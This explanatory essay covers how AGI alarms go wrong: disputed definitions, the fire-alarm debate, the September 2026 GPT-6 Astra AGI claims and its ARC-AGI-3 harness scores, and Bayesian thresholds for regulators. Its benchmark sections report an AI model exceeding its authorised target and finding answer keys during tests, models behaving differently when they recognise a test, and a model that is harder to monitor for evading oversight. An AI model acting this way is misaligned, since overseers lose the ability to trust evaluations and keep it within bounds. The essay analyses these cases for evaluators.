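# False and Premature AGI Alarms: How They Arise, How They Can Be Exploited, and How Institutions Can Respond

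## What an AGI alarm is and how it can be wrong

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for an AI system with abilities as broad as a human's. An AGI alarm is any claim, test result, report or incident that people take as a sign that an AI system has reached, or will soon reach, AGI or some comparably dangerous capability.

When a minister, a regulator or the board of a rival company hears such an alarm, nobody outside the developer has had time to examine the system, so the evidence that would settle whether AGI has arrived does not exist yet. These decision-makers must choose whether to wait for that evidence and risk acting too late, or act at once and risk shutting down something harmless because of a rumour.

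The claims often give an institution little useful information. In November 2026 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on X that superintelligence (intelligence far beyond any human's) had undeniably arrived. Two days earlier a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had announced that he and the company's model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture from the 19th century. Musk named no model and gave no evidence, as El Cronista reported in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill that most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice. An official who read both posts would have learned very little about what any system can do, partly because Musk and LeCun were judging AI by different standards.

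### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from 2018, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). This definition counts only economically valuable work, and a system need not outperform humans at all of it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a stricter definition in an interview with Big Technology, requiring a system to exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all".

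A model could outperform people at most of the work in the economy but learn nothing after its training ends, so that it repeats a mistake a client corrected days earlier. Such a model would meet OpenAI's definition but not Hassabis's, since people learn as they go. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) lists continuous learning, better memory and more reliable reasoning among the things Hassabis thinks current systems lack.

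Other definitions are much easier to meet. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. By their standard, AGI has existed for several years, although the same models fell far short of OpenAI's definition.

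Some scholars doubt that the term "AGI" is worth defining. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, writes that AI researchers hotly dispute whether it means anything coherent, even as governments and large companies base important decisions on it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, list an "illusion of consensus" among the traps that talk of AGI makes worse. In the subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar at Georgia Tech, calls AGI itself an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance".

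If the concept of AGI really is empty, an announcement of AGI cannot be true, or false in any useful sense. Institutions would still have to respond. An official who cannot say whether a system is AGI can still ask whether it can break into a power grid or help someone design a pathogen, and tests can help answer those questions. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI itself. The executives who announced its arrival in September 2026 did not define the term. Anyone who receives such a claim has to establish what the speaker means by AGI before checking whether the claim is true.

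### Five kinds of error

An alarm is *false* if the capability or danger it warns of is absent. OpenAI hesitated to release the weights of its 2019 language model, GPT-2 (the learned numbers needed to run it), because it was unsure of the effect on society. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls this "a misplaced worry" but says it led the company to release models step by step and learn from each release. As chief executive of OpenAI, which sells GPT-2's successors, Sam Altman is hardly a neutral judge. "False" seems fair if the worry was about harm from GPT-2 itself, but "early" may be the better word if it was about what cheap machine-written text would eventually do to public life.

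A *premature alarm* is a warning about something that does arrive, but later than the warning implied. In December 2025 Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030, and he has since moved to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide. If AGI arrives in 2040, that last forecast will have been premature, and if it never arrives, the forecast will have been false. If AGI has not arrived by 2030, nobody will be able to tell yet which of these is the case. So a critic who calls an AGI warning false has usually shown only that it has not come true yet.

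A *fabricated alarm* is one that the person raising it does not believe. For example, an employee of one developer might doctor a test log to make it look as if a rival's model had copied itself to an outside server. The alarm would be fabricated even if, unknown to the employee, the model really had copied itself. An alarm based on thin evidence is not fabricated if the person raising it believes it. Musk's post rested on thin evidence, but nothing suggests that he disbelieved it.

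An alarm can also be *true but misread*. When a Woolworths store in Manchester caught fire in 1979, ten people died, all of them in the restaurant. Grace (2021) collects accounts of diners who saw the smoke and heard the alarm but thought they had time to finish the meals they had paid for. She is not certain that this explains the deaths, since the alarm may have sounded too late to help. The AI equivalent would be a laboratory that correctly measures a dangerous capability but dismisses the result as a bug in the test.

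A *missed alarm* is a real capability or danger that sets off no alarm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was writing about the dangers of AI long before the current boom, gives the example of Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later Fermi ran one at the University of Chicago, and most of the world first learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.

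### Yudkowsky's fire-alarm argument

Yudkowsky used Fermi's story in 2017 to argue more broadly that there is no fire alarm for AGI and never will be. His argument starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill in a questionnaire, then piped smoke into the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those who sat with two actors told to stay calm. In five of the eight groups made up of three real participants, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

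In Yudkowsky's reading, each student was worried but tried not to look panicky while glancing at the others for guidance. The others were doing the same, so everyone saw calm faces. A ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms turn out to be nothing. Yudkowsky argues that people still leave when it rings because it creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, that they can walk out without looking foolish.

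He argues that the signs of AGI will only ever be smoke, meaning evidence that people can dispute. One reason is that the first impressive feats are the ones that turn out to have a shortcut. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it mainly showed that a computer could beat the world chess champion without the real progress towards general intelligence that some people had expected it to need.

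Another reason is that researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels. Work at the frontier always feels hard, so this feeling gives no warning that AGI is near. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI scientists, most of whom thought AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers. He also cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could carry out every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but when asked the nearly equivalent question about every *occupation*, they gave the same chance within 121 years. He thinks such answers are guesses shaped by what is respectable to say. If he is right, people who wait for an agreed sign before acting will not have acted by the time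 AGI arrives.

### Grace's objections

Grace, who studies the future of AI at the research group AI Impacts, agrees with about half of this but rejects the part about fire alarms. Her simplest objection is that fire alarms do not reliably get groups moving. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rings, but the participant sitting among calm actors stays put. In another film, people hear an alarm and wait for instructions, then move quickly once a fire warden in a vest tells them to go. If people often ignore alarms, it is hard to see how an alarm could assure everyone that leaving is acceptable. This evidence is informal, since nobody wrote up the rerun, but the Manchester fire supports the same conclusion.

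She also questions the psychology. Latané and Darley themselves favoured a different explanation, that people who see others relaxed do not interpret the smoke as dangerous. The students who had stayed said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam, air-conditioning vapour or smog, and two suspected a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. In an earlier experiment by the same pair, people who heard someone having a seizure in another room were slower to help if they believed that others could hear it too. Embarrassment explains that result poorly, because those others could not see how they reacted. The difference matters for AI because an official who sincerely believes a warning is harmless needs better evidence, and permission to speak up will not help him.

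Grace thinks fire alarms work through a mixture of more ordinary mechanisms. She guesses that they mostly help by alerting people who have seen little sign of a fire, for instance because they are asleep. They also let a nervous person cite the alarm instead of their own fear. She thinks authority plays a big part too, because in schools and dormitories an alarm invokes a rule that somebody made long before, when making it did not look cowardly. All of these mechanisms work in degrees, and none requires everybody to agree at a single moment. She thinks society usually becomes cautious gradually, as when someone mentions a smell, someone else goes to check, and concern rises or subsides. Scientists and governments came to restrict ozone-destroying chemicals and to debate the risks of recombinant DNA in roughly this way, after small groups had worried first. She does not claim that this process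 is fast enough for AI, and suspects it may not be.

Events since then have supported part of each account. Yudkowsky expected scientists to go on disputing the signs however strong they became, and LeCun's answer to Musk is a fair example. But the embarrassment about raising an alarm has largely gone. Hassabis can tell a newspaper that AGI is coming "soon" and keep his standing, and no single event seems to have made that possible, which is closer to Grace's gradual escalation. Yudkowsky worried that people would be too ashamed to raise an alarm. Where that shame has faded, people raise alarms more readily, and more of those alarms will be wrong.

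Unlike Yudkowsky, Grace concludes that people could build an alarm for AI, as they do for fires. They would choose a measurable benchmark in advance, agree on the precautions to take if a system reached it, and get an authority to back the arrangement. She concedes that such an alarm need not be accurate, just as burnt toast can set off a dormitory fire alarm. But inaccuracy is much less tolerable when the response is to halt an industry or confront a foreign state than when it is to stand outside for ten minutes.

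A *warning shot* is a limited real incident that gives evidence of a larger danger. An example would be an AI agent that escapes its test environment and disables one hospital's computers for a day before engineers stop it. Unlike either kind of fire alarm, a warning shot requires that something has actually gone wrong, although people may still misjudge what further danger it indicates. It also doesn't guarantee a response. Yudkowsky doubts that a shock reforms institutions that were failing badly beforehand. He compares them to a country careless enough to protect bank accounts with nine-digit passwords stored in plain text, which he would not expect to improve its security after thieves publish a hundred million of the passwords.

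### From signal to stand-down

An alarm that an institution handles fully passes through six stages, which the Riemann episode can illustrate. The *signal* is the raw observation, here a proof that a researcher says he produced with Claude. The *claim* is what somebody asserts based on the signal, here Musk's statement that superintelligence has arrived. *Confirmation* is a second check by a method or body whose errors are independent of the first, here a line-by-line review of the proof by mathematicians with no stake in Anthropic.

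If they find it sound, they have confirmed a theorem, but Musk's claim is still unresolved. *Interpretation* means working out how much of the work Claude did and what success in mathematics implies about abilities in other areas. LeCun's remark about driving bears on the second question. The *decision* is how the institution responds, from doing nothing to imposing an emergency restriction. *Stand-down* is the formal end of that response, once the institution judges the alarm false or has dealt with the danger.

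Real cases do not always follow this order. A government may have to decide before anyone has confirmed anything, and a fabricated claim can circulate with no signal behind it. A missed alarm never enters the chain. Stand-down is the easiest stage to leave out of a plan. A restriction that an official imposed for a week because of a rumour can stay in force for years if nobody is responsible for lifting it.

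## How capability tests produce false readings: the GPT-6 Astra claims

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended his briefing for reporters by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He was more guarded in the rest of the briefing, saying he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but leaving users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI a "blurry thing" and said OpenAI had at first expected a moment that everyone would recognise as its arrival, but it had not happened that way. The headline of Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), published on the day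 of the launch, left out these qualifications.

Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to Fortune (2026), he credited Astra and the 100,000 Nvidia chips that had trained it, after deleting an earlier post that gave the number as 300,000. On the same day OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

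TechSpot (2026) noted that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026) examined the first in March. That declaration relied on a definition about building a billion-dollar company. In September he gave no definition, so nobody can tell whether he was repeating the first claim or making a new one. Brockman reshared Huang's post and added that the AGI era had come "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", a claim that probably no test result for Astra would count against.

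Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, accused Huang of attempting a "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Marcus granted that Astra showed important advances in some areas, such as programming, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought that no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge Astra against. The article also quotes Sam Altman, Brockman's chief executive at OpenAI, who had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

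Most of these replies were about the word "AGI". But Brockman had also made a claim that others could check. He said Astra had saturated a test named ARC-AGI-3, meaning it had scored about as high as the test allows.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

ARC-AGI-3 consists of hundreds of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests that are easy for people but hard for AI systems. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the player gets no instructions, rules or stated goal. To win, a player has to try things, watch what changes, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. People with no training can solve every game. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the test came out in March 2026, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scoring highest at 0.37 per cent.

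These percentages reflect how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline, not the share of games solved. The score squares the ratio, so if people typically finish a level in 10 actions and a model takes 20, the model gets a quarter of the credit. People who finish a level but use more actions than the baseline lose credit in the same way, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

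ARC Prize also changed its human baseline. It first used the second-best human player on each level, so one unusually efficient run could set the standard. It then switched to the median player, as its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The median reflects ordinary human play more fairly, but it is also easier to beat.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses and published both results on launch day. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes Astra saves, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work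 stays usable.

OpenAI had explained a few weeks earlier why memory matters so much here. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two of its staff describe watching an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, struggle with the games. The official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so at each move Sol had to work out the game again. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI obviously prefers the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show the same pattern:

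| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

Constantin notes in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness.

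Her title still overstates the case. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent, an eightfold improvement that did not depend on the adapter. The most widely shared comparison, Astra's 99.9 per cent against Sol's 7.8 per cent, did mislead people, because the two figures came from different harnesses. The Next Web admitted that it had printed the comparison without that caveat.

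The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, say that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with their harness, against an official score of 30.16 per cent. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and no one has independently verified it. If the claim is correct, a near-perfect score is weaker evidence of Astra's abilities than it seemed.

The right score depends on what an official wants to know. The Standard score is better for comparing models or tracking progress over time, because every model gets the same minimal interface. The adapter score is closer to the performance a customer can get from Astra. An official worried about misuse should probably start from the adapter score, which is higher, because a criminal has no reason to choose software that limits the model's memory.

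### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

Astra's most impressive result is its efficiency. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, points out that these figures come from the adapter run and cover only the levels Astra completed. The second limit matters little because Astra must have completed nearly all the levels to score 99.9 per cent.

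ARC Prize also observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Memorisation is unlikely to explain Astra's performance, because ARC Prize tested it on unpublished games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that keeping tasks unpublished guards against leaks. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, called Astra a "meaningful step change" in a statement included in OpenAI's launch announcement.

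Kamradt nevertheless declined to call it AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can, as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-3 tests efficiency only on small puzzle games in which the same action always has the same effect. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the foundation said when it launched the test that saturating it would not prove AGI, because such games leave out the open-ended complexity of the real world. Learning a new puzzle in a few dozen moves does not show that a system could learn to run a hospital ward, where the rules are unclear and feedback may take weeks.

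ARC Prize once wrote that we could declare AGI when a system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". Astra learns these games more efficiently than humans do, so a sceptic could accuse the foundation of changing its standard. I think the foundation's defence is sound, since its definition covers *any* skill, but its earlier sentence made it easy to make the kind of announcement Brockman made.

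Push to Talk quotes a remark that solving the test would not prove AGI, but that while the test remains unsolved we can be very confident AGI is absent. The harness effect weakens the second claim. Sol's score of 13.3 per cent looked like evidence that the model could barely learn, but part of the problem was software that kept wiping its memory.

### Where the outside checks disagree

On 10 September the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests of general intelligence researchers have proposed over the decades. It found good evidence on several and none on others. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models. The scores it collected also vary widely. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench,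 which tests office workflows across several applications.

The society also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' work. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped formalise and check it.

Marcus applied a much harder standard. He and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had drawn up ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. By Marcus's count, Astra succeeds at one or two. He is scoring a test he helped write, although he and Brundage set the threshold in advance. The consultancy Forrester objects that the ten tasks describe something closer to superintelligence.

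Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, was more impressed. OpenAI quotes Epoch researcher Greg Burnham as saying that Astra's work marks the end of one era and the start of another. The FrontierMath tier has only 43 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that after its first scored run, Astra solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

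The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one index, and its scores are the hardest to interpret. Live Science reported that Astra scored 61, the same as Sol, and trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra was level with Fable 5.1 and 6 points ahead of Sol. The firm's page for Astra gives a different score, 57 at maximum effort. The firm had moved to a new version of the index on 7 September, which probably explains much of the discrepancy. A journalist could have used the index to report either that Astra was no improvement on Sol or that it was joint best in the world.

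Some of the disagreement arises because the bodies measured different things. Astra can be a large advance in mathematics and on puzzles that test learning, and a modest one across a broad mix of tests, yet still fail most of Marcus's tasks. The remaining dispute is about how much a system must do to count as generally intelligent.

### The argument that AGI is already here

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies a definition the firm had published 13 months earlier, so Forrester can't be accused of choosing one to fit Astra. The definition's first stage of AGI requires some ability to learn from experience and to clarify goals with a human. Astra passes the learning requirement "just barely", because it loses what it learns when the run ends and it needed OpenAI's special harness. Demis Hassabis, whose definition requires every human cognitive ability, could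 accept all of these observations and still say that AGI has not arrived.

Months before Astra, *Nature* published a more ambitious case. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* (2026), Eddy Chen and three colleagues argued that existing systems had already reached human-level intelligence. They relied on performance across benchmarks and on success at the Turing test. The reasoning behind that test is that we judge other people's minds by what they say and do, since we can't inspect them directly, and it seems unfair to demand more of a machine.

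In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of the reply they published in the same journal, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar situations but has since come to mean only high scores on fixed tests. Developers can train for those tests, and human judges can be gullible. For example, the chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test with conversational tricks.

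They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs the birds had never seen, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason about people. In a more recent experiment, language models and humans often agreed on how reliable news sources were, but when the evidence was thin, the models gave confident answers while the humans tended to hold back.

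The reply predates Astra, and the results on hidden games are evidence against its claim that models fail at novelty, at least for games. The results don't test its point about confidence on thin evidence, because ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure reliability. The argument about inner processes matters less to an institution facing an alarm than it does to philosophers. A model that can write working attack software is dangerous whether or not it understands what it is doing. The process matters mainly because it affects whether good behaviour in a test will carry over to untested situations.

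### Other ways a test can mislead

Faulty questions, like a harness, can make a model look weaker than it is. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6 per cent of the test. It found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The flaws therefore affect at least 16 per cent of the whole test. A model that scores very high may have learned to pass the faulty checks, and OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

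Such contamination makes a model look stronger than it is. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, Astra scored 100 per cent and Sol 78.5 per cent. OpenAI acknowledged that exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected such results, and built a new version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra's score fell to 39 per cent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the new vulnerabilities could be harder. A score of 39 per cent on fresh vulnerabilities is still worrying, and OpenAI gave Astra its "critical" cybersecurity rating. An official who learned only that the 100 per cent score was inflated might wrongly conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

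Models can also cheat. OpenAI gave Sol difficult or impossible tasks, without the safeguards of the released product, to see whether it would stay within its instructions. Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time. Evaluators must decide how to count such runs. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 honestly, finds the answer key in another 30 and fails the rest. Its score is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if the evaluator discards the runs in which it cheated, and 70 per cent if only the final answer matters. The lowest figure is the best guide to the skill the test was meant to measure. But it leaves out the cheating, which an official would want to know about because a model that can break into an answer key may be able to break into other things.

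Developers can report a better headline figure by choosing among several runs. OpenAI gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 per cent in a draft announcement sent to journalists and 99.9 per cent in the published version. These figures match ARC Prize's results for maximum and high effort, respectively, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better run. The difference is trivial here, but the gap between a typical run and the best one could be large on a test where scores aren't already near the maximum. OpenAI also changed Astra's reported hallucination rate, the share of answers in which it makes things up, from 4.2 to 2.0 per cent after launch, then changed it back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, attributed the shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with small changes to get the best scores.

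A different problem is that a test with too few hard tasks stops distinguishing between strong systems. On the Standard harness, Astra gained 24 points when ARC Prize raised its reasoning effort from medium to maximum. In the adapter, the same change added 0.2 points because there was almost no room left to improve. A much more capable successor would also score about 99 per cent. If a government had tied its alarm to this test, the alarm would have gone off for Astra but could not have shown whether later systems were more capable.

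### When a model recognises the test

An evaluation can miss growing danger because of a ceiling on its scores, or because the model has learned to behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Suppose an evaluation asks a model to attack the network of an invented company that has no website and suspiciously tidy files. A model whose training rewarded caution in situations like this may hold back, then use the same skill when a real customer asks for help with a real network. The evaluators would record a low score and miss a dangerous capability. This can happen even if the model has no intention of deceiving them.

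Evaluators can try to catch this by reading the model's reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test. Axios reported that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight, although the model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require. If monitoring becomes more difficult, evaluators will find it harder to tell a model that can't do something from one that just didn't do it during the test.

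## How sensitive an alarm should be

Capability tests can make a harmless system look dangerous or a dangerous one look harmless. Anyone who turns such a test into an alarm has to decide which mistake to risk more often. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the mid-20th century for radar and other electronic signals, can guide that decision.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a regulator tests how well new AI models can break into computer networks, and raises an alarm whenever a model scores above 60. If the model is dangerous, an alarm is a *hit* and silence is a *miss*. If the model is harmless, an alarm is a *false alarm* and silence is a *correct silence*. As long as some harmless models score higher than some dangerous ones, no threshold will eliminate both misses and false alarms.

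Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate the choice of threshold with an invented example about glaucoma, a disease that raises the pressure in the eye. Healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. In a magazine article, *Better Decisions through Science* (2000), they add that a doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 20 or above catches 90 per cent of the people who have it, but also tells half of the healthy people that they are ill. With a threshold of 35, the doctor would wrongly diagnose very few healthy people but miss more than half of the sick ones.

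They also give illustrative figures for breast cancer. If doctors order further tests whenever the probability of cancer reaches 5 per cent, they might find 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they lowered the threshold to 2 per cent, they would find 15 more of every 100 cancers and alarm 30 more of every 100 healthy women.

The only way to reduce both errors at once is to improve the test. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie-detector tests, including their use on US government employees, makes this point about any imperfect test. For AI, an improvement might be questions that no model saw in training, or a harness that doesn't repeatedly erase the model's memory.

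A threshold that suits one purpose may be wrong for another. Swets and colleagues describe how laboratories chose thresholds for HIV tests to keep infected blood out of the donated supply, then kept the same thresholds when they began using the tests to diagnose people. A false positive does more harm when it frightens a healthy person than when it leads a blood bank to discard a pint of clean blood. The same problem could arise if a developer chose a low threshold for ordering extra tests and a government later used it to trigger emergency powers.

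Analysts would choose the glaucoma threshold by checking which people with recorded eye pressures went on to lose vision. Nobody can do this for AGI, because there are no agreed cases to check a test against. It is more feasible for a narrow capability such as breaking into a network, since evaluators can set up a realistic target and see whether the model gets in.

### What a positive result is worth

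The probability that an alarm is right depends heavily on how common dangerous models are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2 per cent of new models are dangerous, and that the test catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless models. The alarm therefore sounds 67 times and is right 18 times, or about 27 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

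P(danger, given an alarm) = (0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

Harmless models set off 73 per cent of the alarms, even though the test flags only 5 per cent of harmless models. A regulator who took an alarm to be 95 per cent likely to be right would therefore be mistaken. A pass is much more reliable, because only 2 of the 933 models that pass, or about 0.2 per cent, are dangerous.

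The table shows how the same test performs with other base rates. The last column assumes that the model also fails a second, equally good test whose errors are independent of the first's.

| Share of models that are dangerous | Probability of danger after one alarm | Probability of danger after two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 39% |
| 2% | 27% | 87% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |

The National Research Council found that the base rate mattered more than a lie detector's accuracy or threshold. It imagined an agency with 10,000 employees, 20 of whom were serious security violators. A test more accurate than any real lie detector, with a threshold that caught 16 of the 20, would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, so only about 1 per cent of those it flagged would be guilty. But if police were questioning suspects and half of them were guilty, a less accurate test could be right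 for 81 per cent of the people it flagged. In the same way, a positive result means more for a model that investigators already had reason to suspect than for one tested in a routine check.

### When a second test helps

In the illustrative example, the second test would flag about 16 of the 18 dangerous models that the first test flagged, and 2 or 3 of the 49 harmless ones, so the probability that a flagged model is dangerous rises from 27 to 87 per cent. But requiring two positives means the regulator misses almost 4 of the 20 dangerous models instead of 2.

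The gain is much smaller if the tests share errors. Suppose both use questions that had leaked into the models' training data, so that the second test also wrongly flags half, or about 25, of the 49 harmless models that the first test flagged. Two positives then give a probability of only 40 per cent. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, the probability stays at 27 per cent. Swets and colleagues warn that counting the same information twice distorts the estimate. For example, three newspaper reports of the same leaked test log give an official only one piece of evidence.

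Running many different tests creates the opposite problem if a single positive is enough to raise the alarm. Suppose a developer gives a harmless model 20 independent tests, each with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The probability that all 20 come back negative is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 per cent, which leaves an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. With a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the chance would be 64 per cent. An official who hears about one alarming result should therefore ask how many other tests the developer ran.

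### When to act

Whether a 27 per cent chance of danger justifies a response depends on what the response costs. Let *p* be the probability of danger, *L* the loss that acting would prevent, and *C* the cost of acting. Doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average, while acting costs *C* whether or not the danger is real. Acting is cheaper on average if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which is the same as saying:

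act if *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

Meteorologists have long used this rule to decide when a forecast is worth acting on. Roulston and Smith (2004) apply it to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Answering the boy's call costs six villagers an hour's work each, which at $10 an hour comes to $60. A wolf that eats three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore call if he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent. If he follows that rule, as many as 90 per cent of his calls could be false alarms even if he makes no mistakes.

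The rule assumes that *p* is known and that the cost of acting is the same each time. Under the rule, the best policy is the one with the best average result, which may not suit someone who cannot survive a single very bad outcome. The rule also assumes that the institution can respond to every alarm. Swets and colleagues mention airlines checking wings for cracks. The lives at stake favour a sensitive test, but cracks are so rare that it would produce more false alarms than the industry could handle.

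A regulator facing the illustrative alarm might consider two measures. Keeping the model off the open internet for a week costs 1 per cent of the loss it would prevent, while shutting down every service that uses the model costs a third of that loss. The table gives the average cost of each policy after a first alarm, as a share of the possible loss. It assumes that the second test is free, makes errors independently of the first and finishes before any harm occurs.

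| Measure | Ignore the alarm | Act at once | Act only after a second positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1% of the loss | 27% | 1% | 3% |
| Costs a third of the loss | 27% | 33% | 12% |

The regulator should take the less burdensome measure at once, because waiting would let a few dangerous models through while sparing very little burden. It should wait for confirmation before taking the more burdensome measure, because acting on a single alarm would be worse on average than ignoring it.

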